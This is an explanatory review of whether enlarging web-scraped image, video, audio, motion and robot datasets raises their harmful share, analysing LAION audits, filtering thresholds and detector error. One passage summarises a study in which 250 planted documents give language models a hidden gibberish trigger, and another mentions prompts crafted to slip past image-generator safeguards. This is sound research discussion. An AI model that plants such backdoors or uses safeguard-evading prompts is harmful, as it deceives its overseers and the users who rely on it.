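# Does scaling with scraped data raise the share of harmful content in image, video, audio, motion and robot datasets?

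## What scraped data, harmful content and harmful share mean

Models that interpret or generate images, video, sound, human movement or robot actions learn from large collections of examples. Developers have enlarged many of these collections by scraping, which means automatically copying material from websites and platforms. The web contains hate speech, pornography, violent footage and illegal images, and some of this material ends up in training data. Whether the harmful share of a dataset rises as the dataset grows has no single answer, partly because the evidence differs between media and partly because "harmful behaviour" can mean two things.

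Harmful content can mean behaviour recorded in the data, such as a slur in a caption or a kick in a motion clip, or it can mean what a trained model does. *Human Motion Unlearning* (De Matteis, Migliarini and colleagues, 2025) uses "toxic" for both, applying it to any motion that depicts violence, self-harm or another action that could be unethical or dangerous when a model synthesises it. But a model can also combine individually harmless movements into a harmful one. In one of the paper's examples, a request for a man who "pulls his arm back and then swings it forward" can yield a punch. Counting the punches in a dataset is therefore not enough to predict how many a model will generate.

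### Shares, counts and output rates

Suppose a dataset has N items, and H of them meet a stated definition of harm. H is the harmful count and H/N is the harmful share. The harmful output rate is the fraction of the trained model's outputs under a stated test that are harmful.

The number of harmful items in a dataset can rise while their share falls. If a dataset grows from one million images, 5,000 of them harmful, to ten million images, 20,000 of them harmful, the count quadruples but the share drops from 0.5% to 0.2%. Which figure matters depends on the harm. Each image of child abuse records a crime, so the count matters even when the share falls. For a model's general tendency to produce insults, the share is a plausible measure to track.

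The harmful share of a dataset also depends on how its items were collected. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, ran automated accounts that posed as users aged 13 to 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. When the accounts searched for harm-related keywords, 35–56% of the videos returned were harmful. In ten of the twelve combinations of country and age, this share was 1.5 to 7.5 times the share they encountered by scrolling. Scraping the same platform through search terms or through a feed could therefore produce datasets with very different harmful shares.

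Output rates have the same weakness, because they depend on the prompts. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) describes two common test sets for image generators. I2P contains about 4,700 real prompts from the web, collected with keywords related to NSFW content ("not safe for work", the usual label for sexual and other explicit material). SneakyPrompt contains roughly 200 prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards, so a 10% rate on it is not comparable with a 10% rate on I2P.

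### From web crawl to image-text dataset

LAION-400M, LAION-5B and CommonPool are open examples of scraped datasets. The non-profit group LAION made the first two, and a mostly academic team built CommonPool for a benchmark called DataComp. All three start from data collected by Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the web since 2008. It publishes a snapshot about once a month, and recent ones cover around three billion pages each.

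Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, first ran a program over the code of these pages to pick out every image with alt-text. Alt-text is the wording a website stores with an image so that a screen reader can speak it aloud or a search engine can index it. The dataset uses it as the image's caption, although nobody wrote it for that purpose and it is often poor. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those with alt-text had uninformative words such as "text" or "blank". Many site owners also write alt-text to rank higher in search results.

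The LAION team then downloaded the images, dropped very small files and very short captions, and tested whether each caption fitted its picture. For this they used CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) after training it on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, u, and a text into a list of the same length, v. Training pulls the lists of true pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The match score is the cosine of the angle between them:

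score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dataset builder picks a threshold and discards every pair below it. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) chose 0.3 for *LAION-400M* after looking at examples. For LAION-5B, the threshold was 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest. This step alone removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidate pairs and left 5.85 billion.

The largest cut after download, CLIP filtering, selects for how well the text matches the image, so a degrading caption can score well if it fits the picture. In their audit of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues found that CLIP filtering was more likely to exclude material relating to LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions, while large quantities of images from sexually explicit websites survived both this filter and the earlier NSFW filter. Lowering the CLIP threshold is one way to get a larger dataset from the same web, but the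 added data has then passed a weaker test than the original data.

Deduplication can miss many repeated images. LAION-400M's builders removed repeats by comparing web addresses and alt-text, so the same picture stayed in the dataset if it appeared at two addresses. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, cite an estimate that nearly 30% of the English-language part of LAION-5B, or 700 million pairs, are duplicates. Duplicates change the harmful share if harmful images recur more or less often than harmless ones.

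LAION screened for safety last. Its builders used CLIP to try to filter out illegal content, but they kept and labelled material that was only potentially offensive. A classifier gives each image an NSFW score between 0 and 1, and whoever downloads the dataset decides what to leave out. The classifier marked 3% of LAION-5B as NSFW. The CommonPool team instead discarded about 19% of its 16.8 billion downloaded pairs as NSFW (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023, *DataComp*).

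Much of an apparent difference between datasets can come from screening settings, so CommonPool's sixfold higher figure doesn't mean its raw material was six times as bad. Gadre and colleagues screened captions as well as images, did so before any CLIP matching, and chose a strict threshold. On a sample of 40,000 images, their image classifier flagged 14.4% at a threshold of 0.1 and 7.2% at a threshold of 0.3. Google's commercial detector flagged 3.5% of the same sample.

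The builders publish a table of links and captions, without the images. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that every user of CommonPool has to scrape the web again to get the images. Links stop working and pages change, so two people who download the same dataset a year apart will have somewhat different collections.

### Video, sound, movement and robots

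Video and audio clips rarely come with anything like alt-text. Dataset builders usually copy them from a platform, most often YouTube, and take descriptions from titles, tags, transcripts or a captioning model. AudioSet, a widely used sound dataset, is a list of two million ten-second YouTube clips. Safety screening can be light. *AudSemThinker* (2025) reports searching a dataset scraped from YouTube for terms related to child abuse, hate speech, sexual content and harassment, and finding none. It otherwise relies on YouTube's own rules.

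Motion data consists of the positions of a body's joints over time. A studio can record it from performers in marker suits, or software can estimate it from existing video. Most robot data is recorded deliberately, by having a person steer the robot through a task while the system logs camera images and commands. Scraped material reaches robots indirectly, because a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, usually starts from a model already trained on web images and text.

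Curated capture is material that people record or commission for a dataset. It includes studio motion capture, robot demonstrations and read speech such as VCTK, in which speakers read newspaper sentences aloud. It can also contain harmful content. For example, HumanML3D, a large motion-capture collection, includes fights that people chose to record. The LibriVox audiobook library is a borderline case. Volunteers record old books for it, and dataset builders later copy the recordings. The copies are scraped data by definition, though they sound like curated read speech. They also contain the language of the period when the books were written.

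### The turn to web sources

The best evidence on how far scraping has displaced deliberate recording covers text, speech and video. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, examined 3,916 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024: 3,717 of text, 95 of speech and 104 of video. Datasets often repackage older ones, so the team traced each by hand to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of repositories and papers.

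Longpre and colleagues found that web crawls, social media platforms and synthetic data have overtaken all other data sources since 2019. Speech data once came mainly from telephone calls, recruited speakers and audiobooks, but internet video has replaced these since 2018. YouTube now supplies nearly a million hours each of speech and video, while the next most common sources supply less than 100,000 hours. They attribute the change to a need for scale and variety that small, human-curated datasets cannot meet, even where developers prefer such datasets for their quality.

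The scraped share is lower when counted by dataset instead of by hour. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) identified 175 datasets in recent audio research and classed 24% of the speech datasets, 32% of the sound datasets and 36% of the music datasets as scraped. Both findings can be true if a few scraped datasets are very large. Hours are the better measure of what a model trains on.

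Synthetic data doesn't fit neatly into either category. A single 2024 release of nearly seven million AI-generated videos shifted the distribution of video sources in Longpre and colleagues' audit. Those videos don't record real events, but a generator trained on scraped data can reproduce patterns from that data. The audit also doesn't cover image, motion or robot datasets, and it traces origins and licences without counting harmful items.

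### What auditors count, and with what

Audits of multimodal data look for five broad kinds of harm: hate and abuse directed at groups, sexual content, violence, illegal images (above all child sexual abuse material, or CSAM) and demeaning associations. The first four are properties of single items, so each has a harmful share. Demeaning associations are patterns across a whole dataset, so a harmful share cannot measure them. For example, Agnew and colleagues measured which words appear with "woman" and which with "man" more often than chance would predict in the transcripts of nine audio datasets. "Baby" and "beauty" were associated with women, and "power" and "dead" with men, but a sentence is not harmful just because it contains "woman" and "baby".

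To find harmful items, auditors have four instruments. Classifiers are the only one that can judge the meaning of billions of items. Birhane and colleagues ran captions through pysentimiento, an open-source language tool that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful, targeted at a group or individual, or aggressive. From its scores they defined the Hate Content Rate (HCR):

HCR = 100 × (sampled captions scoring above the threshold) / (captions sampled)

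The HCR is the harmful share of captions only, as measured by one classifier. Classifiers miss coded and unfamiliar language. The text filter that Gadre and colleagues used, for example, handled acronyms, innuendo and languages other than English poorly. Classifiers also miss harm in a medium they don't check. Birhane and colleagues found extremely toxic captions on inoffensive images that an image-only filter had passed. Classifiers flag harmless items too, which can greatly inflate the measured share when real harm is rare. Video remains hard to classify even for recent models. The best of the four that Saffari and Pierri tested reached an agreement of 0.42 with native speakers' labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

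Keyword lists are easy to run, and anyone can inspect them. They miss tone of voice, anything that happens without speech, and any insult that doesn't use a listed word. They also flag harmless uses of the listed words. Profanity is not always abuse, and lists that include the names of minority groups can remove those groups' own writing.

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images, so an auditor can search for CSAM without viewing it. It misses any image not yet on the list. Cropping or recompressing a file also prevents an exact fingerprint from matching, though looser "perceptual" fingerprints tolerate some editing.

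Human review catches irony, context and sound that the other instruments miss, but reviewers disagree with one another. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) notes that most content moderation benchmarks merge differing labels into a single answer treated as correct. The work can also distress reviewers, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) lists annotators' welfare as a constraint on collecting such labels. Most importantly, people can review only a very small part of a dataset. If 0.3% of a dataset is harmful, a reviewer who checks 300 random items has about a 41% chance of seeing no harmful items.

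## When growth raises the harmful share and when it lowers it

Growing a dataset does nothing to its harmful share by itself. What matters is how the added data compares with the data already there. If the original has N₁ items with a harmful share of s₁, and the added data has N₂ items with a share of s₂, the share of the enlarged dataset is the average of the two, weighted by size:

s = (N₁s₁ + N₂s₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

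Suppose a dataset has one million clips, 1% of them harmful. Adding nine million clips, 2% of them harmful, raises the harmful share to 1.9% and the number of harmful clips from 10,000 to 190,000. If only 0.5% of the added clips are harmful, the share falls to 0.55%, but the number still rises to 55,000.

If the larger version of a dataset contains the smaller one, an auditor can also use the formula to calculate the harmful share of the added data from the two versions' sizes and harmful shares. This is worth doing when growth is modest, because the overall share then changes only slightly even if the added data is much more harmful. If a dataset grows by a tenth and its harmful share rises from 1% to 1.1%, the added data is 2.1% harmful, more than twice the original share.

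Adding data from the same source under the same rules does not change the harmful share, apart from sampling error. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and drew 1% and 10% of them at random to make smaller versions. All three versions should have almost the same harmful share, although the largest should have about a hundred times as many harmful items as the smallest. The LAION datasets did not grow this way, because their builders changed settings between releases.

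### What makes added data better or worse

Some datasets have grown because their filters were loosened. Schuhmann and colleagues recount that Conceptual Captions, an early web-scraped collection, went from 3 million pairs to 12 million after researchers relaxed its filters. Birhane and colleagues measured a rise in hateful captions between two LAION datasets, and they give LAION's lower threshold for how well an image must match its caption as one possible reason.

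Whether a looser match threshold lets in worse data depends on how harmful items score. A filter changes the harmful share by the ratio of two pass rates:

share after = share before × (pass rate of harmful items / pass rate of all items)

In their audit of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues sorted the websites behind some 400,000 samples by topic. Of these samples, 4,104 came from sites in an NSFW category that covered pornography, nudity, extremism and violence. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of them, or 25%, compared with about 30% of all samples, so the share from such sites fell only from 1.03% to about 0.87%. The filter removed a larger proportion of samples with explicit captions. Among the 4,104 samples, the team found 211 with sexually explicit English text, and only 11 of those passed, so such captions became roughly a sixth as common.

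On this evidence, a looser threshold would let explicit captions back in much faster than images from explicit sites. But eleven captions are little evidence, and the pairs just below a threshold may differ from most of what the filter discards. Tightening the threshold also has a drawback. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on five billion CLIP-filtered pairs did worse on tests of cultural diversity than models trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size.

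Birhane and colleagues also suggest that LAION's scraper drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl as it tried to reach five billion pairs, though they did not measure this. It is plausible if a scraper reaches well-kept sites before poorer ones. But a bigger crawl also takes in more shops, schools and company pages, and online shops were already among the most common sources in CommonPool.

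Adding languages can raise or lower the harmful share and make it harder to measure. About 60% of LAION-5B's captions are either in a language other than English or too short or odd for a program to identify their language. The match filter also treats languages unequally. In Hong and colleagues' sample, 48% of English pairs passed it, well above the overall rate. Text filters are often weak outside English, so the harmful share of a dataset's Hindi material, for example, could rise while the dataset's measured harmful share falls.

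Removing duplicates can raise or lower the harmful share. Suppose a million images include 10,000 harmful ones, and each harmful image appears four times on average while each harmless one appears 1.25 times. Removing the copies leaves 2,500 harmful and 792,000 harmless images, so the share drops from 1% to 0.31%. If the harmful images are instead unique and the harmless ones still repeat, as product photographs often do, the share rises to 1.25%. An auditor who compares a deduplicated dataset with an older one full of copies could mistake this change for an effect of size.

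Stricter safety filters lower the harmful share of the data they are applied to. *MONET* (2026) describes a collection of web images whose builders kept LAION images only if they also appeared in a later, safety-checked release of LAION's English data. This removed 1.29 million images. The builders then ran three detectors and deleted any image that at least one of them flagged, which removed another 1.19 million and left 118.6 million. Deleting an image after a single flag catches more harmful images but also removes more harmless ones. If two detectors made unrelated errors, and each found 80% of harmful images and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, together they would find 96% and wrongly flag nearly 2%.

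Synthetic images could also move the share in either direction. Generators that block sexual or violent prompts add mostly harmless images to the web, but Hong and colleagues note that people also use image generators to make CSAM and sexual pictures of real people without their consent. LAION-5B should contain few synthetic images, because its builders filtered the data between September 2021 and January 2022, before OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022. A newer scrape can pick up harmful images that did not exist then.

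### How detector error can look like a trend

Auditors of very large datasets cannot observe the true share directly. They observe the fraction of items that a detector flags, which mixes real hits with false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Sensitivity is the fraction of harmful items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the fraction of harmless items that it flags. When almost every item is harmless, even a tiny false positive rate can produce about as many false flags as correct ones.

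Suppose that the true share of harmful content is 0.3% and the detector's sensitivity is 80%. With a false positive rate of 0.20%, the observed share is about 0.44%. If a larger version of the dataset has the same true share but contains more material that the detector wrongly flags, the false positive rate might rise to 0.25% and the observed share to 0.49%. An auditor would then report a rise of about 11% in harmful content, although the true share had not changed. A bigger sample would not help, because it reduces random error but not the detector's bias.

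Real detectors can also produce enough false positives to obscure changes in the harmful share. The first NSFW image classifier that the LAION team trained flagged 96.45% of the NSFW images in a test set, but also 7.96% of the harmless ones. At those rates, a dataset with a true share of 1% would have an observed share of 8.8%. Tripling the true share to 3% would raise the observed share only to 10.6%. The classifier that replaced it flagged 3% of LAION-5B, so its false positive rate on that data cannot be much above 3%.

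Error rates are likely to shift as a dataset grows. Birhane and colleagues cite research in which classifiers trained on hate-speech datasets labelled tweets in African-American English as abusive at a substantially higher rate. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, a second tool that LAION used to tag disturbing images can flag Halloween costumes, films, games and comics. A scrape that included more costume shops would then appear to contain more disturbing images. Error rates also depend on a filter's settings. When Gadre and colleagues tried lowering the threshold of their text filter below 0.1, false positives rose sharply.

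The detector's sensitivity can also change, and when it falls, the detector misses more of the harmful content. If the larger version in the example contained more languages that the detector handles poorly, and sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, the observed share would drop by 14% even if the true share stayed the same.

People can correct for this by checking flagged items from both versions. In the example, about 55% of the flags would be correct in the smaller version and 49% in the larger, and checking roughly 1,300 flags per version would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Checking harmless items instead would take some 140,000 per version for the same chance of telling a false positive rate of 0.20% from one of 0.25%. Multiplying each observed share by its fraction of correct flags gives 0.24% for both versions, so the apparent rise disappears. Checking flags cannot reveal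 harm that the detector missed, so a change in the detector's sensitivity calls for a separate search among the unflagged items.

### Share and count as predictors of learning

Even with a perfect audit, it would be unclear whether the share or the count of harmful examples better predicts what a model learns. That depends partly on how long developers train. Wang and colleagues trained each of their models on 100 billion examples, which meant a hundred passes through the one-billion version of their dataset and one pass through the full version. If 0.1% of the pairs in each version were harmful, every model would process 100 million harmful examples, but those from the smaller dataset would be one million different examples repeated a hundred times, while those from the larger one would all be different. With equal training, the share determines how often a model trains on harmful material,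 and the count determines how varied that material is. If a developer trains for longer on the larger dataset, the number of exposures also rises.

Frequency in the training data strongly predicts how well image models handle ordinary concepts. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests and counted how often each appeared in both the picture and the caption of pairs in five training datasets. They compared these counts with the zero-shot performance of 34 models, meaning performance on tasks for which the models had no specific training. It rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

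performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Each tenfold increase in examples brings roughly the same gain. The pattern held when the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images.

Udandarao and colleagues did not set out to test harmful concepts. If violent acts follow the same line, though, going from 10,000 harmful clips to 55,000, as in the earlier example, would produce about three-quarters of the gain from a tenfold increase, even though the share nearly halved. But the study cannot separate the effect of count from the effect of share, because within any one dataset a concept with ten times the count also has ten times the share.

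A comparison across two sizes of dataset comes closer. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, asked how many pictures of a person or an art style an image generator needs before it can imitate them. Training many models with different numbers of pictures would have cost too much, so they used existing versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They assembled four sets of 400 people or styles that were common or rare in the training data. For each person or style they estimated the number of training images, generated 1,000 new ones, and scored the resemblance with a face- or style-recognition model. An algorithm then found the number of training images at which the scores jumped:

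| Training dataset | Image-text pairs | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (the English part of LAION-5B) | 2.3 billion | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

LAION-5B is about 2.5 times the size of its English part. Its thresholds should therefore be about 2.5 times as high if only the share mattered, and the same if only the count mattered. They are 1.2 to 1.7 times as high, which is closer to the result expected from the count alone. Verma and colleagues attribute this difference to a different text encoder, the component that processes the prompt. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only two datasets and the encoders differ too. The method also assumes that every picture of a person contributes equally, but the model imitated some people poorly when most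 of their pictures also showed others.

With thresholds like these, the share would still be a poor guide to an individual's exposure. If someone has 150 pictures in a dataset of 400 million and 600 in a dataset of five billion, their share is about two-thirds lower in the larger dataset, but their number of pictures has passed the highest threshold in the table.

The cleanest experiments on whether the number or the share of harmful examples matters more used only text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data of language models to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger ones trained on proportionally more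 clean text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In a second experiment, the team varied the share of bad examples from 0.1% to 5% and again found that their number largely determined whether the attack succeeded. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger.

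This result doesn't transfer easily to scraped insults. Such a trigger phrase is absent from ordinary text, so no clean example trains the model to respond to it differently. Ordinary abuse shares its words and settings with harmless material, so the harmless examples counteract the abusive ones.

For such diffuse influence, theory favours the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the quantity that training minimises as a mixture, where ε is the share of bad data:

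loss = (1 − ε) × loss on clean data + ε × loss on bad data

When data is plentiful, the best model under this formula depends on ε and not on the size of the dataset. In the team's language-model runs, the damage to general text prediction grew roughly as Cεᵃ, where C and a both changed with model size and length of training. Each run compared a poisoned model with a clean one trained on the same amount of text, so the count of bad examples rose along with the share, and the runs can't separate the two effects. The claim that the share matters rather than the count is therefore based mainly on the theory.

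A low share can also block learning. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and tested whether language models could recall the facts. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing, even after about 3,000 exposures to each one. Its recall began to climb only above 30%, while larger models needed a lower share. Gu and colleagues explain that training devotes a model's limited capacity to whatever most reduces the total error, and storing many separate facts from a small part of the data may reduce it less than other uses of that capacity.

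These findings are compatible because a single trigger takes up little of a model's capacity, while 320,000 biographies take up a great deal. By analogy, whether a model can reproduce one slur or one much-copied image may depend on the number of such examples in the training data, while its overall tone may depend on their share. This distinction is a guess for images, sound and movement, since all three experiments used text.

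### Does scale average out the noise?

Supporters of very large scrapes have argued that enough web data makes its noise harmless. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a model on over a billion image-text pairs without expensive filtering and concluded that the scale of their data "can make up for its noise". Birhane and colleagues criticise this reasoning, which assumes that correct captions elsewhere will average out the wrong ones.

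On accuracy, the evidence supports Jia and colleagues. Schuhmann and colleagues trained CLIP models on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION image-text pairs. With the same large amount of training, models given more data consistently recognised everyday objects better, but they did not do better on some specialised medical images.

Averaging works on errors that point in random directions. If each caption carries an independent error of typical size σ, the error in the average of n captions is about σ/√n, so a hundred times as much data cuts it tenfold. Adding a constant bias b changes the result:

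error of the average ≈ b + σ/√n

Adding more data from the same source does not remove the systematic error, b. Captions that sexualise women contribute to b because they keep erring in the same direction. A caption about shoes on a picture of a cat is random noise, because the next mistaken caption will be wrong in some other way.

The three versions of Wang and colleagues' dataset are an unusually good test because random sampling kept their composition the same and all the models had equal training. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs brought no significant gain on standard benchmarks built around Western images, but it helped with rarer material. One model's accuracy at identifying where a household photograph came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and searches in less common languages such as Telugu improved.

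Gender bias did not shrink as the data grew. When the models had to label random images "male" or "female", they labelled about 85% of them "male" at every scale. From 1 billion to 100 billion pairs, the figure rose from 83.2% to 85.2% for the smallest model, fell from 88.2% to 85.5% for the middle one and barely moved for the largest. Associations between gender and occupation, such as "secretary" versus "manager", also did not weaken between 10 billion and 100 billion pairs. Wang and colleagues report that scale reduced gaps in accuracy between groups. The gap between world regions narrowed for all three models, but the gap between income groups narrowed clearly only for the smallest.

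The test covers skewed associations and provides little evidence about abuse, because the team removed harmful images with a commercial detector before training. The gains in rare languages are still a reason for caution. Telugu makes up 0.036% of the data, or 360,000 pairs in the smallest version and 36 million in the largest. If that growth helps a model learn Telugu, it would presumably also help it learn an equally rare kind of harmful image that the detector missed.

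## Image and caption datasets audited at two sizes

Only one published audit appears to have measured the harmful share of a scraped image dataset at two sizes. Birhane and colleagues compared the captions of LAION-400M with those of LAION-2B-en, a dataset 5.6 times as large that forms the English part of LAION-5B. A classifier flagged 0.298% of the captions in the smaller dataset as hateful, targeted or aggressive, and 0.344% in the larger one. The rise is too large to be explained by chance, but the two datasets also differ in ways other than size.

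### Earlier audits of single datasets

In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew the scraped dataset 80 Million Tiny Images after researchers found racial slurs among its labels. The curators of ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, advocated removing 2,674 of its 2,832 categories for people (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021, *Multimodal datasets*).

That paper is also the first audit of LAION-400M. The researchers typed harmless words such as "big", "aunty" and "Asian" into LAION's search page and got pornographic images. Since the search tool could have caused this, they also searched the captions directly. They found 34,516 captions containing "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia. In 34% of these, the caption or the web address also contained a term such as "porn", "sex", "adult" or "hot". The figure was 28% for "latina" and 16%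 for "nun".

Such crude word matching probably overstates the problem. If the search counted parts of words, "hot" matched every web address containing "photo", and even a whole-word search for "adult" would match a nun costume in adult sizes. LAION's automatic tags marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspicious "desi" pairs as NSFW. The audit cites this as evidence that the tags are unreliable, but some of the untagged pairs could be false matches.

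LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the whole dataset was NSFW. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*, reports that the team checked 3,456 pairs by hand and found 12 that were NSFW, or 0.35% (95% interval roughly 0.2% to 0.6%). Both findings can be true, because pornography may be rare overall but common next to words for women and ethnic groups. At a rate of 0.35%, LAION-400M would contain about 1.4 million NSFW images.

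The hand check also supports the auditors' doubts about the tags. The automatic tagger caught only four of the twelve NSFW images and wrongly flagged 73 harmless ones. The tagger's results alone would have put the NSFW share at 2.2%, about six times the hand-checked figure.

### How the two-size comparison worked

LAION distributes the smaller dataset as 32 files and the larger one as 128. Birhane and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 rows from each file and ran the captions through pysentimiento's hate-speech model, trained to detect misogyny and racism. A caption counted towards the main Hate Content Rate (HCR) if the model scored it above 0.5 out of 1 for hatefulness, targeting or aggression.

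| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text pairs | 414 million | 2.32 billion |
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| HCR | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% interval | 0.292–0.304% | 0.341–0.347% |
| Range across files (hateful score) | 0.26–0.33% | 0.297–0.382% |
| Implied number of flagged captions | 1.2 million | 8.0 million |

*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the audit, lists some captions with their scores. A pornographic description of a bound woman being hit scored above 0.9 for hatefulness, targeting and aggression. A caption claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants scored 0.902 for hatefulness but only 0.024 for targeting. A plea to tell a man to "BURN these pants!!" scored 0.517 for aggression, and a personalised T-shirt slogan beginning "shut up" scored 0.559 for targeting.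 These last two captions count towards the HCR, though few people would call them hate speech.

The examples also show that the HCR mixes different kinds of harm. Several of the highest-scoring captions are pornographic, so a rise in the HCR could come from more violent pornography, more racist text or both.

### How large the rise is

The classifier flagged about one caption in 336 in the smaller dataset and one in 291 in the larger. That is 46 more flagged captions in every 100,000, a relative increase of about 15%.

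The audit's abstract instead gives a rise of "nearly 12%". This figure compares the nearest ends of the two intervals, the top of the smaller dataset's and the bottom of the larger one's:

(0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304 ≈ 12%

The figure is deliberately cautious, and 15% is the better single estimate. The interval for the difference itself is a rise of 13% to 18%.

Birhane and colleagues plotted the HCR at every threshold, and the larger dataset had the higher rate throughout for all three scores, so the result does not depend on the choice of 0.5. At the lowest thresholds, the rate for hatefulness reached about 0.7% in the larger dataset and 0.6% in the smaller one.

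Both versions of the audit give the same figures, 0.298% and 0.344%, for captions that exceed the threshold on any score and for captions that exceed it on hatefulness alone. The two measures could agree to three decimal places only if very few captions exceeded the threshold on another score but not on hatefulness, as the ones about trousers and T-shirts did. One of the labels may be wrong. The comparison between the datasets is still valid if each pair of figures uses the same measure for both.

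Birhane and colleagues also calculated a separate rate for each of the 160 files and compared the two groups with a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. The t-values were 14.48 for hateful captions, 13.80 for targeted ones and 4.44 for aggressive ones. A value of 2 is often enough to call a difference statistically significant. They also report a Cohen's d of 2.64 for hateful captions. Cohen's d is the difference divided by the typical spread between files, and statisticians usually call 0.8 large.

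These tests add less evidence than their size suggests, because the files appear to be random portions of each dataset rather than 160 separate trials of dataset growth. Drawing 100,000 captions at random from a dataset with a rate of 0.298% would alone give the file rates a standard deviation of about 0.017 percentage points, which fits the observed range of 0.26% to 0.33%. Sampling four times as many captions per file would have halved that standard deviation and doubled Cohen's d without changing the rise in hateful captions. The file-level results do rule out a few unusual files as the cause of the difference.

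### The number of flagged captions and the added data

The implied number of flagged captions grew about 6.5 times, from 1.2 million to 8.0 million, while the dataset grew 5.6 times. If the rate had stayed at 0.298%, the larger dataset would have contained 6.9 million flagged captions. Dataset size therefore accounts for about five-sixths of the increase, and the higher rate accounts for the rest, about 1.1 million captions.

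Birhane and colleagues use a similar calculation to warn against projecting from a small dataset to a large one. Applying the upper end of LAION-400M's interval to 2.32 billion pairs gives at most 7.1 million flagged captions, while the interval measured on the larger dataset starts at 7.9 million. They put the upper end of that second interval at 8.6 million, but its upper rate of 0.347% gives about 8.05 million. This discrepancy doesn't affect their warning, which depends only on the lower end.

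The rate in the added data depends on how much the datasets overlap. Schuhmann and colleagues describe LAION-400M as a subset of LAION-5B. If all of LAION-400M lies within the English part, LAION-2B-en, the other 1.9 billion pairs must have a rate of about 0.354%, 19% above the original rate, to bring the total to 0.344%. If the two datasets had no pairs in common, all of LAION-2B-en would be new, at 0.344%. In both cases the added data has a higher rate than the original, by a similar margin.

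### What else changed between the two releases

Attributing the rise to size requires ruling out the other differences between the datasets. The best documented difference is the CLIP threshold. According to Schuhmann, thresholds of 0.28 and 0.29 had "seemed okay in many cases" for LAION-400M, but the team chose 0.30 to be conservative. It used 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. The preprint describes the reasons for the change as unclear and suggests that the builders may have wanted to exceed five billion pairs.

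A looser threshold could plausibly produce a rise of this size, because CommonPool pairs with explicit captions were far less likely than others to pass a CLIP filter. Hong and colleagues also found that images from stock-photo sites, which usually have bland captions, passed far more often than any other category. Loosening the threshold should therefore raise the share of explicit captions and lower the share of stock photos. If a quarter of LAION-2B-en's pairs scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and the rest had the same HCR as LAION-400M, an HCR of 0.48% in that quarter would explain the whole rise.

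Anyone with the original files, which list the match score of every pair, could check this by dropping the pairs below 0.30 and recalculating the HCR. If the rate fell back to about 0.298%, the threshold would be the likely cause of the increase, whereas a rate still near 0.344% would suggest that the threshold had little effect.

Birhane and colleagues suggest that LAION drew on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl. An auditor could test this by using the web addresses in the files to compare the mix of websites in the two datasets, and then comparing the HCR of captions from websites that appear in both.

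The builders may also have filtered pornography differently in the two datasets. For LAION-400M, they dropped pairs that the tagger had marked as NSFW or uncertain if the captions mentioned children or teenagers. In the announcement of LAION-5B, Romain Beaumont (2022) mentions only a CLIP-based filter for illegal content. "Teen" is a common word on pornographic sites, and many pornographic captions count toward the HCR. If the LAION-5B filter removed fewer of these captions, the HCR would rise for a reason unrelated to size.

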